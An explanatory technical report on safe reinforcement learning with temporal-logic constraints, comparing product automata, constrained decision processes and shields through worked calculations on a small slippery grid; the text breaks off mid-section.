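# Safe reinforcement learning with formal logical constraints: automata, constrained decision processes and shields

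## The problem, the vocabulary and a small slippery grid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions in a simulator or steers a machine, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning with formal logical constraints, the designer writes the task or the safety rules as a formula in temporal logic ("never enter lava", "reach the goal, then go back to the start"). The learning method works from that formula, so the designer doesn't have to guess which rewards would produce the wanted behaviour.

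Researchers have developed three families of methods for this. Product-automaton methods translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress on the task, and train the agent to maximize the probability of making the formula true. Constrained Markov decision processes keep an ordinary reward and set a limit on an expected cost. Shields check the agent's actions and block those that are too risky. The proofs for each family establish different things under different assumptions, and the wording can hide this because "safe with high probability" has at least two meanings. We can calculate the differences in a world small enough to work out by hand.

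### The grid

The world is a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre. The agent starts in the bottom left cell, S, and must reach the bottom right cell, G. Lava lies below the bottom row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free |
| Middle row | free | wall | free |
| Bottom row | S (start) | free | G (goal) |
| Below | lava | lava | lava |

From each cell, the agent can move towards any neighbouring free cell. From S it can move up or right, and from the cell between S and G it can move left or right. A move to the right along the bottom row ends in the intended cell with probability 0.9 and in lava with probability 0.1. Every other move always reaches the intended cell. Once the agent enters G or the lava, it stays there forever.

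The agent has two sensible routes. The short one goes right twice. Both moves are slippery, and the agent gets through them with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it ends in lava with probability 0.19. The long route takes six moves around the wall (up twice, right twice, down twice) and carries no risk.

### States, policies and discounted reward

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The grid is an MDP with nine states: eight free cells and the lava. The floor between S and G is equally slippery no matter how long the agent has been moving around.

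A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind names one action per state. For example, the short route is the policy "right in S, right in the next cell". A policy can also choose at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin and takes the short route on heads and the long one on tails ends in lava with probability 0.095, half of 0.19. Other policies depend on the past. The policy "visit the top left corner, come back to S, then go right" needs memory, because the agent is in S twice and must act differently the second time. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and every probability quoted for a policy is taken over the runs it produces.

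Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards along a run and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. On the grid, the learner receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches G and no other reward, and γ is 0.9. The expected return is then 0.81 × 0.9² = 0.656 for the short route and 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for the long route.

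### Why a reward alone gives no promise

A learner that maximizes its discounted reward on this grid takes the short route, and in 19 percent of runs it burns and never reaches the goal. The discount makes saving four moves worth more than avoiding that risk.

A designer could raise the discount factor. The learner prefers the long route, which always reaches the goal, only when γ² exceeds one minus the slip probability, which here means a γ above 0.949. If the agent slipped only 2 percent of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.99, and no single value below 1 works for every floor. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general limit. Without knowing the transition probabilities, a designer cannot convert "reach the goal" or "stay safe" into discounted rewards and guarantee that a near-optimal policy for the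 rewards is also near-optimal for the original objective.

Training is more dangerous than using the trained agent. An agent that knows nothing about the floor has to try the slippery moves to learn that they are slippery, and in ten tries it falls at least once with probability 0.65. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) attribute the lack of safety guarantees partly to this need to explore. They add that an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned may still choose unsafe actions, even if the designer penalised them during training.

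Penalties help on the grid, but only up to a point. If the agent is charged 1 for entering lava, the value of the short route falls to 0.493, below the long route's 0.531, so the agent walks around. On a safer floor, with a slip probability of 0.06, the same penalty leaves the short route at 0.616, so the agent takes it and ends in lava with probability 0.116. If the designer wanted that probability below 0.1, the penalty that worked on the more slippery floor now fails. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe the cause in *Position*, which is about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets how performance is traded against the requirement, but it doesn't specify the level of the requirement. They object to penalties only for requirements that nobody means to trade away, not for soft preferences.

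Sometimes no penalty works. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two actions. One passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, and leaves the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. If the aim is to reach the goal without ever touching a bad state, the second action is the right choice for any p below 1, since the first always fails. Suppose the discount is 0.8, the reward at the goal is 1, and each step in a bad state carries a penalty r. The discounted penalty is then 0.8r for the first action, and 4r with probability p for the second. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent correctly choose the second action. At p = 0.3, the second action's expected penalty is 1.2r, which exceeds 0.8r however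 large r is, so raising r only strengthens the agent's preference for the first action.

Littman and colleagues grant that the example is a bit contrived, but they report the same effect in large, natural state spaces. They attribute it to discounted reward, which adds up expected visits to bad states, while the aim depends only on whether the agent ever visits one. One bit of memory recording whether the agent has already visited a bad state would fix this, and an automaton provides this kind of memory.

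The "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for rewards that depend only on the present step. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states. Every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the bad one optimal. If the acceptable policies need not all be optimal, a reward can make each of them score higher than the bad one in this example. The result therefore does not rule out reward as a tool. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, but they need a description of the environment as input, which a learner lacks.

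### Labels and temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, goes back to a 1977 paper by Pnueli on checking computer systems. Its formulas use labels, which are true-or-false facts about states, rather than cells or coordinates. The grid needs only three labels: "start" is true in S, "goal" in G and "lava" in the lava. A run that slips into the lava on its second move gives the sequence start, nothing, lava, lava and so on forever. Because a formula refers only to such sequences, the same formula can be used on a grid of any size or slipperiness.

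LTL joins labels with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, build the temporal part from two of them:

- "next φ" is true of a run if φ is true of the run that begins one step later.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it.

The other two operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" stands for "true until φ", and "always φ" stands for "not eventually not φ". "Next" is written ○ or X, "until" is U, "eventually" is ◇ or F, and "always" is □ or G. This G is unrelated to the goal cell.

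A formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. A policy can produce many different runs, so it has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. The table gives this probability for the two routes and for a third policy, pacing, in which the agent moves up and down forever between S and the cell above it.

| Formula | Kind | Short route | Long route | Pacing |
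|---|---|---|---|---|
| next next goal | settled after two moves | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| always not lava | safety | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| eventually goal | reachability | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| (not lava) until goal | safety and reachability | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| always eventually start | liveness | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Always not lava" is a safety property because every run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the part of the run up to the violation an unsafe prefix. "Eventually goal" is a reachability property. A run satisfies it after finitely many steps, but a run that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so later.

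A liveness property is one that no finite run can violate. "Eventually goal" is a liveness property, and so is "always eventually start", which requires the agent to return to S again and again and which no finite run can confirm either. An agent in lava can no longer satisfy "eventually goal", but only because this grid has no way out of the lava. Its run so far doesn't violate the property, because liveness depends only on the labels, and "goal" could still be the next label.

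The combined formula "(not lava) until goal" is the natural way to state the whole task. An agent violates it by touching lava before reaching the goal or by never reaching the goal. The safety half alone is not enough, because the pacing agent satisfies it without ever reaching the goal.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, identify another class, the finitary formulas, whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. One example is "next next goal", which means being at G after exactly two moves. After a finite amount of practice, a learner can give guarantees for these formulas but no others.

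### Every run, a probability or an average

A designer can ask for different strengths of compliance with even a single property, such as "always not lava". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) catalogue seven formulations in current use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For this report, they can be grouped into three kinds: a requirement on every run (strictly, on a set of runs with probability 1), a limit on the probability of a violation, and a limit on an expected cost.

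The strictest kind often cannot be achieved. As Koenighofer and colleagues note, a drone flying among erratic aircraft cannot rule out every collision, and one may have to accept a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a threshold on the probability of ever reaching a bad state, and uses 0.1 in an example. From here on, the grid has the same risk limit, so a run may end in lava with probability at most 0.1. The minimal risk of a state is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there, and it determines whether any policy can meet the limit. On the grid, the minimal risk is 0 everywhere outside the lava, because an agent standing between S and G can still turn back and walk around.

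| Policy | Discounted reward | Probability of lava | Expected steps in lava, first six moves | Safe on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.656 | 0.19 | 1.05 | no |
| Coin toss | 0.594 | 0.095 | 0.53 | no |
| Long route | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Pacing | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The coin-tossing policy meets the limit, even though it takes a 19 percent risk on heads, because the limit applies to the probability over all runs. Readers who are uncomfortable with that would need a different requirement.

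Such limits also depend on how long the agent has to keep going. If it had to cross the slippery floor repeatedly forever, it would eventually fall with probability 1, however small the chance of slipping. For this reason, Koenighofer and colleagues often bound the risk within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

An expected cost is easier to optimise than a probability because it adds up along a run, just as reward does. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so Wachi and colleagues use a cap on the expected number as a conservative substitute for a cap on the probability. This substitute can be much stricter than the original cap. An agent that falls into lava stays there, so the coin tosser spends an average of 0.53 moves in lava over its first six. It would therefore violate a cap of 0.1 on the expected number,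 although its probability of falling in is only 0.095.

Discounting, by contrast, can make the expected cost understate the risk. If entering the lava incurs a one-time cost of 1, discounted by 0.9 per move, the short route's expected cost is 0.163, while its risk is 0.19. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closes most of the gap with a cost whose undiscounted total is the number of unsafe steps minus the risk limit. If the expected total is at most zero, the risk is within the limit. With a discount factor γ just below 1, the risk can exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. However, some policies within the risk limit still violate the cost constraint.

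A limit on average damage does not limit the damage in any single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the action "left" earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and "right" ends the run. If damage may not exceed five units in any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of five applies only to expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average five units of damage, but under the second, a sixth of the runs do no damage and about 13 percent do more than ten units.

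### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

We can analyze any claim that a learning agent is safe, or that it will learn its task, by asking what the guarantee bounds, when it starts to hold, and what someone had to know beforehand.

"Safe with high probability" can mean that the policies tried during learning are likely to be safe, or that a given run is likely to stay safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries during learning keeps its expected cost within budget. This is the first meaning, since the probability is over the randomness in the learning process. The budget limits only expected cost, so single runs may still exceed it, as the paper points out.

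The strongest guarantee in terms of timing holds from the first training step. Wachi and colleagues' survey marks whether each algorithm's safety guarantee covers training or only the converged policy. Methods with a budget on total expected cost mostly aim for safety after convergence, and many of the widely available ones have no theoretical guarantee for either stage. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) similarly observe that all methods that build safety into the objective can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually end up safer but without a formal guarantee.

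A guarantee that holds only in the limit is weaker still. As Alur and colleagues define it, the value of the learned policy approaches the best possible value as the number of learning steps goes to infinity. An agent could take the short route a million times first and still meet this guarantee. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the user picks a tolerance and a failure probability, and after a known number of samples the learned policy is within that tolerance of the best, except with at most that probability. Yang and colleagues proved that in an unknown environment only finitary formulas allow a PAC guarantee, which excludes both "always not lava" and "eventually goal". Guarantees in the limit are still possible for the other formulas. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) credits the first one for LTL to a 2024 method that solves a series of discounted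 problems with discount factors approaching 1, much as the arithmetic on the grid would suggest.

Alur and colleagues describe the usual starting point. The learner knows the states, the actions and the initial state, and it can look up the labels of any state, try actions and start again, but it does not know the transition probabilities. On the grid, the learner knows where the lava is but not that the floor is slippery.

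The next level of knowledge is which transitions are possible. Someone who knows that a rightward move on the bottom row can end in lava, but not how often, can already forbid that move and send the agent the long way round. Koenighofer and colleagues get absolute guarantees from this kind of model by treating the environment as an opponent free to choose the worst possible outcome. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply where no model covers everything that matters for safety.

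Weighing risks also requires the probabilities themselves or trustworthy bounds on them. The short route would respect the limit of 0.1 if the agent slipped no more than about 5.1 percent of the time, so deciding whether the route is permitted means distinguishing a slip probability of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields typically assume such knowledge, which is seldom available in practice. An agent can estimate the slip probability for itself, but on this grid each slip it counts is a fall into the lava.

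## Tracking the task with an automaton

Suppose the designer knows the whole grid, including how slippery every move is. The agent then has nothing to learn about the floor, and any remaining difficulty comes from the task. Here the task is to fetch a key from the top right cell, bring it back to S and never touch lava. The agent can do this without risk in eight moves by going up twice, right twice, and back the same way.

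In the top middle cell, the agent must go right when it doesn't have the key and left when it does. A policy that assigns one action to each cell cannot do both, so its probability of success is 0 even though the task is easy. If it assigns "right" to this cell, the agent never gets home, and if it assigns "left", the agent never reaches the key.

Choosing moves at random helps here, but it is slow. If the agent picks one of the two directions at random in each of the three cells between S and the key, it wanders back and forth and completes the task with probability 1, after 32 moves on average. For some other tasks, random choices don't help at all. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. It needs to remember whether it has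 been to the station, because a policy that depends only on the car's location either never sends it there or, if it gives the trip any positive chance, sends it there again and again.

### The formula and its automaton

To write the key task as a formula, we add a label "key" that is true in the top right cell:

(not lava) until (key and ((not lava) until start))

The agent must stay out of lava until it reaches the key, and then until it reaches S. Entering lava after the delivery doesn't violate this formula. A designer who wants to forbid lava forever can add "and always not lava".

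An automaton for this formula needs four states. It starts in "no key". Each time the agent enters a location, the automaton reads the labels there and changes state as follows:

| Automaton state | Lava | Key | Start | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | failed | key held | no key | no key |
| key held | failed | key held | done | key held |
| done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

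A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches "done". The "failed" state adds the bit of memory that the discounted penalties in Littman and colleagues' example lacked.

### Building the product

The product MDP combines the grid and the automaton into one model. Its states are pairs of a location and an automaton state, such as (top middle, key held). We build it starting from the pair (S, no key). For each action available there, we find each location the agent may reach and the probability of reaching it, update the automaton state using that location's labels, and record the resulting pair. We repeat this for every new pair until no more appear.

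In symbols, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on the labels of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. Three steps of the construction show how this works:

- From (S, no key), "right" leads to (between S and G, no key) with probability 0.9 and to (lava, failed) with probability 0.1.
- From (top middle, no key), "right" leads to (top right, key held) with probability 1.
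- From (above S, key held), "down" leads to (S, done) with probability 1.

Nine locations and four automaton states give at most 36 pairs, but the agent can reach only 22 of them. For example, it can never be in the top right cell without the key, because the automaton registers the key as soon as the agent enters.

| Automaton state | Locations the agent can reach in that state | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
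| no key | S, above S, top left, top middle, between S and G, G | 6 |
| key held | top right, top middle, top left, above S, above G, G | 6 |
| failed | lava | 1 |
| done | all nine | 9 |

Nothing that happens after the delivery affects the result, so we can merge the nine "done" pairs into one, which leaves 14 states. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) likewise discards unreachable pairs with a simple graph search.

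The top middle cell now corresponds to separate product states, so a policy that assigns one action to each product state can move the agent right in (top middle, no key) and left in (top middle, key held). To follow this policy on the real grid, the agent stores the automaton's current state and updates it after each move. This stored state is the only memory the policy needs on the grid, and it needs none on the product.

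Memory can also raise the probability of success. If the key is moved to the cell between S and G and the agent has to bring it to G, the same automaton works with "goal" in place of "start". The best plan is to go right once, which succeeds with probability 0.9, pick up the key, return to S and take the long way around the wall. The agent therefore has to go right from S the first time and up the second. Policies that depend only on the current cell can't do better than the short route's 0.81, even if they choose actions randomly.

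### Tasks that never end

Some tasks never end. Suppose the agent must patrol between S and the top right cell forever. We can write this as "(always eventually start) and (always eventually key)", where "key" is now only a label for the top right cell. No finite run completes this task, so the automaton cannot have a "done" state.

A Büchi automaton handles this by marking some of its states or transitions as accepting. It accepts an infinite run if the run passes through at least one of them infinitely often. For the patrol, two states are enough. The automaton stays in "outbound" until it reads the label "key", then switches to "homebound". It stays there until it reads "start", then switches back through the accepting transition. The automaton accepts the run exactly when the agent completes infinitely many rounds.

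This automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the labels it reads determine its next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula. For example, they can't express "eventually always not start", which requires the agent to leave S for good at some point. The agent may still return after any finite run, so the state of a deterministic automaton can't show whether the last visit has already happened.

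A deterministic Rabin automaton solves the problem with a richer acceptance condition. It has a list of pairs of state sets (L, K) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. To check that the agent leaves S for good, the automaton needs only two states, "in S" and "elsewhere", and one pair, where L contains the first state and K the second. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton.

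A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton keeps the simpler acceptance condition and allows a limited kind of choice. It has an initial part and a deterministic accepting part, which contains all the marked states or transitions. Once the automaton enters the accepting part, it never leaves. In the version that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, the initial part is deterministic too, and the only choice is when to jump to the accepting part and where to enter it. The jump requires no label, and in the product it becomes an extra action for the agent. For "eventually always not start", the agent jumps when it has left S for good, and any later visit to S makes the run fail. Hasanbeig and colleagues draw an automaton for a formula that ends in "eventually always a, or eventually always b", where the agent chooses between two jumps, one for each alternative.

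### Why a freely guessing automaton gives the wrong probability

A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same labels. It accepts a sequence if at least one choice of next states leads to acceptance. A program can look ahead for the right choices if the whole sequence is known, but an agent in an MDP must choose before it knows the outcomes of later random transitions.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an automaton that must guess each symbol, a or b, before reading it. The automaton accepts every sequence, because some series of guesses matches it. If a fair coin produces the symbols, the true probability that the automaton accepts the sequence is therefore 1. In the product, however, the agent must make each guess before the toss, so the chance of n correct guesses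 in a row is 1/2ⁿ, and the computed probability is 0.

The same error can occur on the grid after a single move. The requirement "after the next move, the agent is in lava or it isn't" always holds, but suppose the automaton must guess which before the agent moves. If the agent goes right from S, the best guess is "not in lava", which is correct with probability 0.9. The product therefore gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9 instead of 1.

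Hahn and colleagues show that the product of an MDP and a nondeterministic automaton may understate the best satisfaction probability but never overstates it. Underestimates matter because they can make a good policy look worse than a bad one. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the product gives the correct best probability for every finite MDP. All deterministic automata have this property, and so do limit-deterministic ones that meet a few side conditions, which the usual constructions ensure.

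The jump in a limit-deterministic automaton is also a guess about the future, but the agent can postpone it. In a finite MDP, a run eventually settles into a part of the model where it is fixed which events will recur forever. If the agent waits until then, it can tell which jump is right.

### Accepting end components

The parts of the product where a run may settle are called end components. An end component is a set of product states, with at least one permitted action in each. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and they allow the agent to get from any state in the set to any other. With a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains a marked state or transition. With a Rabin automaton, it is accepting if, for at least one of the pairs, it contains a state from K and none from L.

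In the patrol, the agent can reach 13 pairs of location and automaton state. Nine of them form an accepting end component, in which the agent may make any move except going right from S or down into G. The agent starts inside this component, so it can patrol forever with probability 1. The moves up and down between S and the cell above it also form an end component, but it isn't accepting because the agent never completes a round.

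Now suppose the agent must patrol between S and the cell to its right. Every round includes a slippery move that may end in lava, which the agent can't leave. No end component can contain such a move, so no end component is accepting. An agent that keeps crossing the slippery floor eventually ends up in the lava, so every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that walks straight into the lava.

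The central theorem, which Hahn and colleagues take from earlier work on MDPs, applies to products with automata that are good for MDPs:

**The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component of the product.**

The proof has two parts. Once the agent is inside an end component, it can stay there forever and, with probability 1, take every permitted action in every state infinitely often. If the component is accepting, doing so satisfies the formula. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability 1, so a run that the automaton accepts must settle in an accepting end component.

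An agent that reaches an accepting end component can still fail the task, for example by only pacing next to S when the whole patrol route is available. The optimal policy therefore combines one rule for reaching an accepting component with another for moving within it. Both rules can assign a single action to each product state, so the agent doesn't need to randomize or remember anything beyond the automaton's state.

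### Planning with a known model

Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a formula. When the transition probabilities are known, the model checker builds an automaton from the formula, forms the product of the automaton and the model, searches its graph for accepting end components, and computes the maximum probability of reaching one.

The last step is a system of equations. Take the task with the key between S and G, and let V be the highest probability of reaching "done" from a given product state. Once the agent holds the key, V is 1, because it can turn back and walk around. At S without the key, it can go right or up, so

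V(S, no key) = max { 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, V(above S, no key) }.

Going up doesn't help, because without the key the agent can only come back to S or end up stuck in G. But the equations alone allow a value of 1 for both S and the cell above, since each could take its value from the other. The program must therefore find the smallest non-negative solution, which gives V(S, no key) = 0.9.

A linear program does this by minimising the sum of all the values, subject to the conditions that "done" has value 1, no value is negative, and the value of each state is at least the expected value after each available action. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) uses an equivalent formulation that merges all accepting end components into one final state. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering that state, so the agent's expected total reward without discounting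 equals the probability of reaching it.

The result is an optimal policy and its exact satisfaction probability. The agent needs no training, so the guarantee holds from its first run, but someone must supply every transition probability. If the agent slips with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the policy for the moved key succeeds with probability 0.8, not the calculated 0.9.

The accepting end components depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The designer can therefore establish, without knowing how slippery the floor is, that the original key task and the patrol are achievable with probability 1. The safety games used to build some shields also require knowing only which transitions are possible.

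Policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1 can still differ widely in efficiency. An agent that paces next to S a thousand times during every patrol round satisfies the formula just as surely as one that completes each round in eight moves. Ding and colleagues therefore minimise the average cost per round among the policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. Average cost per step would be the wrong measure, since an agent could lower it by staying in a low-cost part of the model and never completing a round. Their algorithm finds the best policy under fairly restrictive conditions, but otherwise may return a worse one.

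### The size of the automaton

Planning time grows polynomially with the size of the product, but the automaton can be very large. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations from LTL to several types of automata. In the worst case, the size of the resulting automaton is singly exponential in the length of the formula for nondeterministic Büchi automata, and doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin and limit-deterministic Büchi automata. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5.

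Better translations cannot remove this worst case. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) classifies checking an LTL formula on an MDP as 2EXPTIME-complete, so the hardest cases take doubly exponential time. Hahn and colleagues use this to show that no construction of automata that are good for MDPs can be fundamentally faster. Checking a given policy is easier in the worst case than finding the best one. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model without choices, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means a program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially.

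Many formulas produce automata far smaller than these limits, as the four-state automaton shows. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the size of limit-deterministic automata is only singly exponential for a large fragment of LTL, in which no "until" occurs inside an "always".

The smallest automaton isn't necessarily the best for a learning agent. A limit-deterministic automaton may offer very many jumps. A planner can easily choose among them because it works backwards from the accepting part, but a learner has to try them and can't undo a wrong jump. Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata with at most two choices at each step. These are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic.

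### Wrong labels

The automaton's only input from the grid is the labels. If someone labels the top middle cell "key" by mistake, the agent turns around there and returns home without the key. The automaton still reaches "done", and the model checker reports a satisfaction probability of 1. That probability is correct for the given labels, so checking the policy again with the same labels will not reveal the mistake.

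In Ding and colleagues' product, the automaton reads the labels of the state the agent is leaving, so it runs one step behind. This is harmless on infinite runs, but if a run stops after a fixed number of moves, the automaton never reads the labels of the final state. An agent that enters S with the key on its final move therefore gets no credit. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses runs of fixed length and requires the automaton to read the labels of the state the agent has just entered.

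### Formulas satisfied vacuously

Even with correct labels, a policy may satisfy a formula without doing what the designer intended. The standard example is "always (request implies eventually grant)", which says that every request receives an answer. The formula also holds if nobody ever makes a request. Model-checking researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. For a fixed model, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not change whether the model satisfies the whole.

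An agent can also satisfy a conditional requirement by never triggering its condition. Suppose the key is back in the top right cell and the grid task has two requirements: "(not lava) until goal", and "always (key implies eventually start)", so that an agent which picks up the key must later bring it to S. The long route now fails, since it passes the key and ends in G for good. The best satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0.81, and the model checker gives this score to two different policies. One takes the short route and never goes near the key. The other fetches the key, returns it to S and then takes the short route.

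Bacchiani describes a similar pair of paths on a larger grid and proposes a test to tell them apart. The test replaces the required response with an impossible one, so that the agent can satisfy the clause only by never triggering it. On our grid, the clause would become "always not key". Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of successful runs that still satisfy the formula after this change. It is 1 for the policy that avoids the key and 0 for the policy that fetches and returns it.

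A vacuity score can be high whether or not the agent had an alternative. Bacchiani therefore also computes the lowest score among all policies that reach a chosen satisfaction probability. Here the lowest score is 0 even at the maximum satisfaction probability of 0.81, so the environment doesn't force the agent to avoid the key.

The clause about returning the key can influence the agent's behavior even when the score is high. Without the clause, the agent could take the long route and reach G with probability 1. Because of the clause, it crosses the slippery floor instead, even though it never touches the key.

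## Learning to satisfy a formula from experience

The model checker in the previous section needed every transition probability. Suppose instead that nobody knows how slippery the floor is, or even that it is slippery. The agent can still follow the formula's automaton, because it sees the labels of each cell it enters and can update the automaton's state. So it always knows its current state in the product MDP, although it doesn't know where its next action will lead. The designer still has to derive a reward from the automaton so that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

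Many of these methods use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of the return that will follow each action in each product state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that action part of the way towards the result it has just observed. On the example grid, suppose G is worth 1 and lava is worth 0. The agent stands between S and G, its estimate for "right" is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and each shift covers a tenth of the distance. If the agent reaches G, the estimate moves towards 0.9 and becomes 0.54. If it slips into lava, the estimate moves towards 0 and becomes 0.45.

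Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent never estimates the slip probability itself. The balance of rises and falls in its value estimates already reflects that probability. If the agent keeps trying every action and shrinks its shifts at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the correct discounted values, which are 0.81 for this move and 0.656 for the short route as a whole.

### Why the learner needs a discount, and what it costs

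Leaving out the discount can keep the agent from ever completing its task, even though "eventually goal" doesn't require reaching G early. Suppose that, in the task where the agent must bring the key from between S and G to G, all estimates start at 1, except that lava counts as 0. Because the agent sometimes slips, its estimate for "right" in S falls to 0.9. Its estimate for "up" stays at 1 because the cell above S also has an estimate of 1, which itself depends on the estimate for S. The agent therefore goes up and never fetches the key.

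In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain that they use discounting because the equations behind Q-learning can otherwise have several solutions, and the agent may get stuck in a wrong one. A discount factor below 1 leaves only one solution.

But a discount also penalises delay. As the first section showed, a learner rewarded only at G takes the long route if γ² exceeds 1 − s, where s is the slip probability. This threshold rises as slips become less likely.

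| Slip probability | Satisfaction probability of the short route | The learner takes the long route if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.975 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |

When the discount factor is below the threshold, Q-learning converges to the short route, although the long route would satisfy "(not lava) until goal" with probability 1. More training doesn't help, because the estimates are already correct for the discounted reward. The designer would have to know the slip probability to pick a safe discount factor.

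The loss is limited if all the other moves are reliable. The learner prefers the short route only if (1 − s)² is at least γ⁴, so with γ = 0.99 it gives up less than 4 percentage points of satisfaction probability. This calculation assumes that the long route takes six moves. If each move on that route instead succeeds only 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the long route still reaches G with probability 1, but at γ = 0.99 it is worth only 0.015, against 0.794 for the short route.

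### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, take the reward directly from the pairs (L, K) of a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, which is positive in K, negative in L and zero elsewhere. The agent trains once with each function, and the designer then checks the graph of each learned policy to see whether the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

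Their algorithm also needs somewhat less experience, because it counts where each action leads and pools the counts from all product states that share a location. On our grid, a slip updates the same estimate of how slippery the floor is at that location, whether or not the agent was carrying the key.

Sadigh and colleagues claimed that the method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever one exists, if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted the claim with two small examples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

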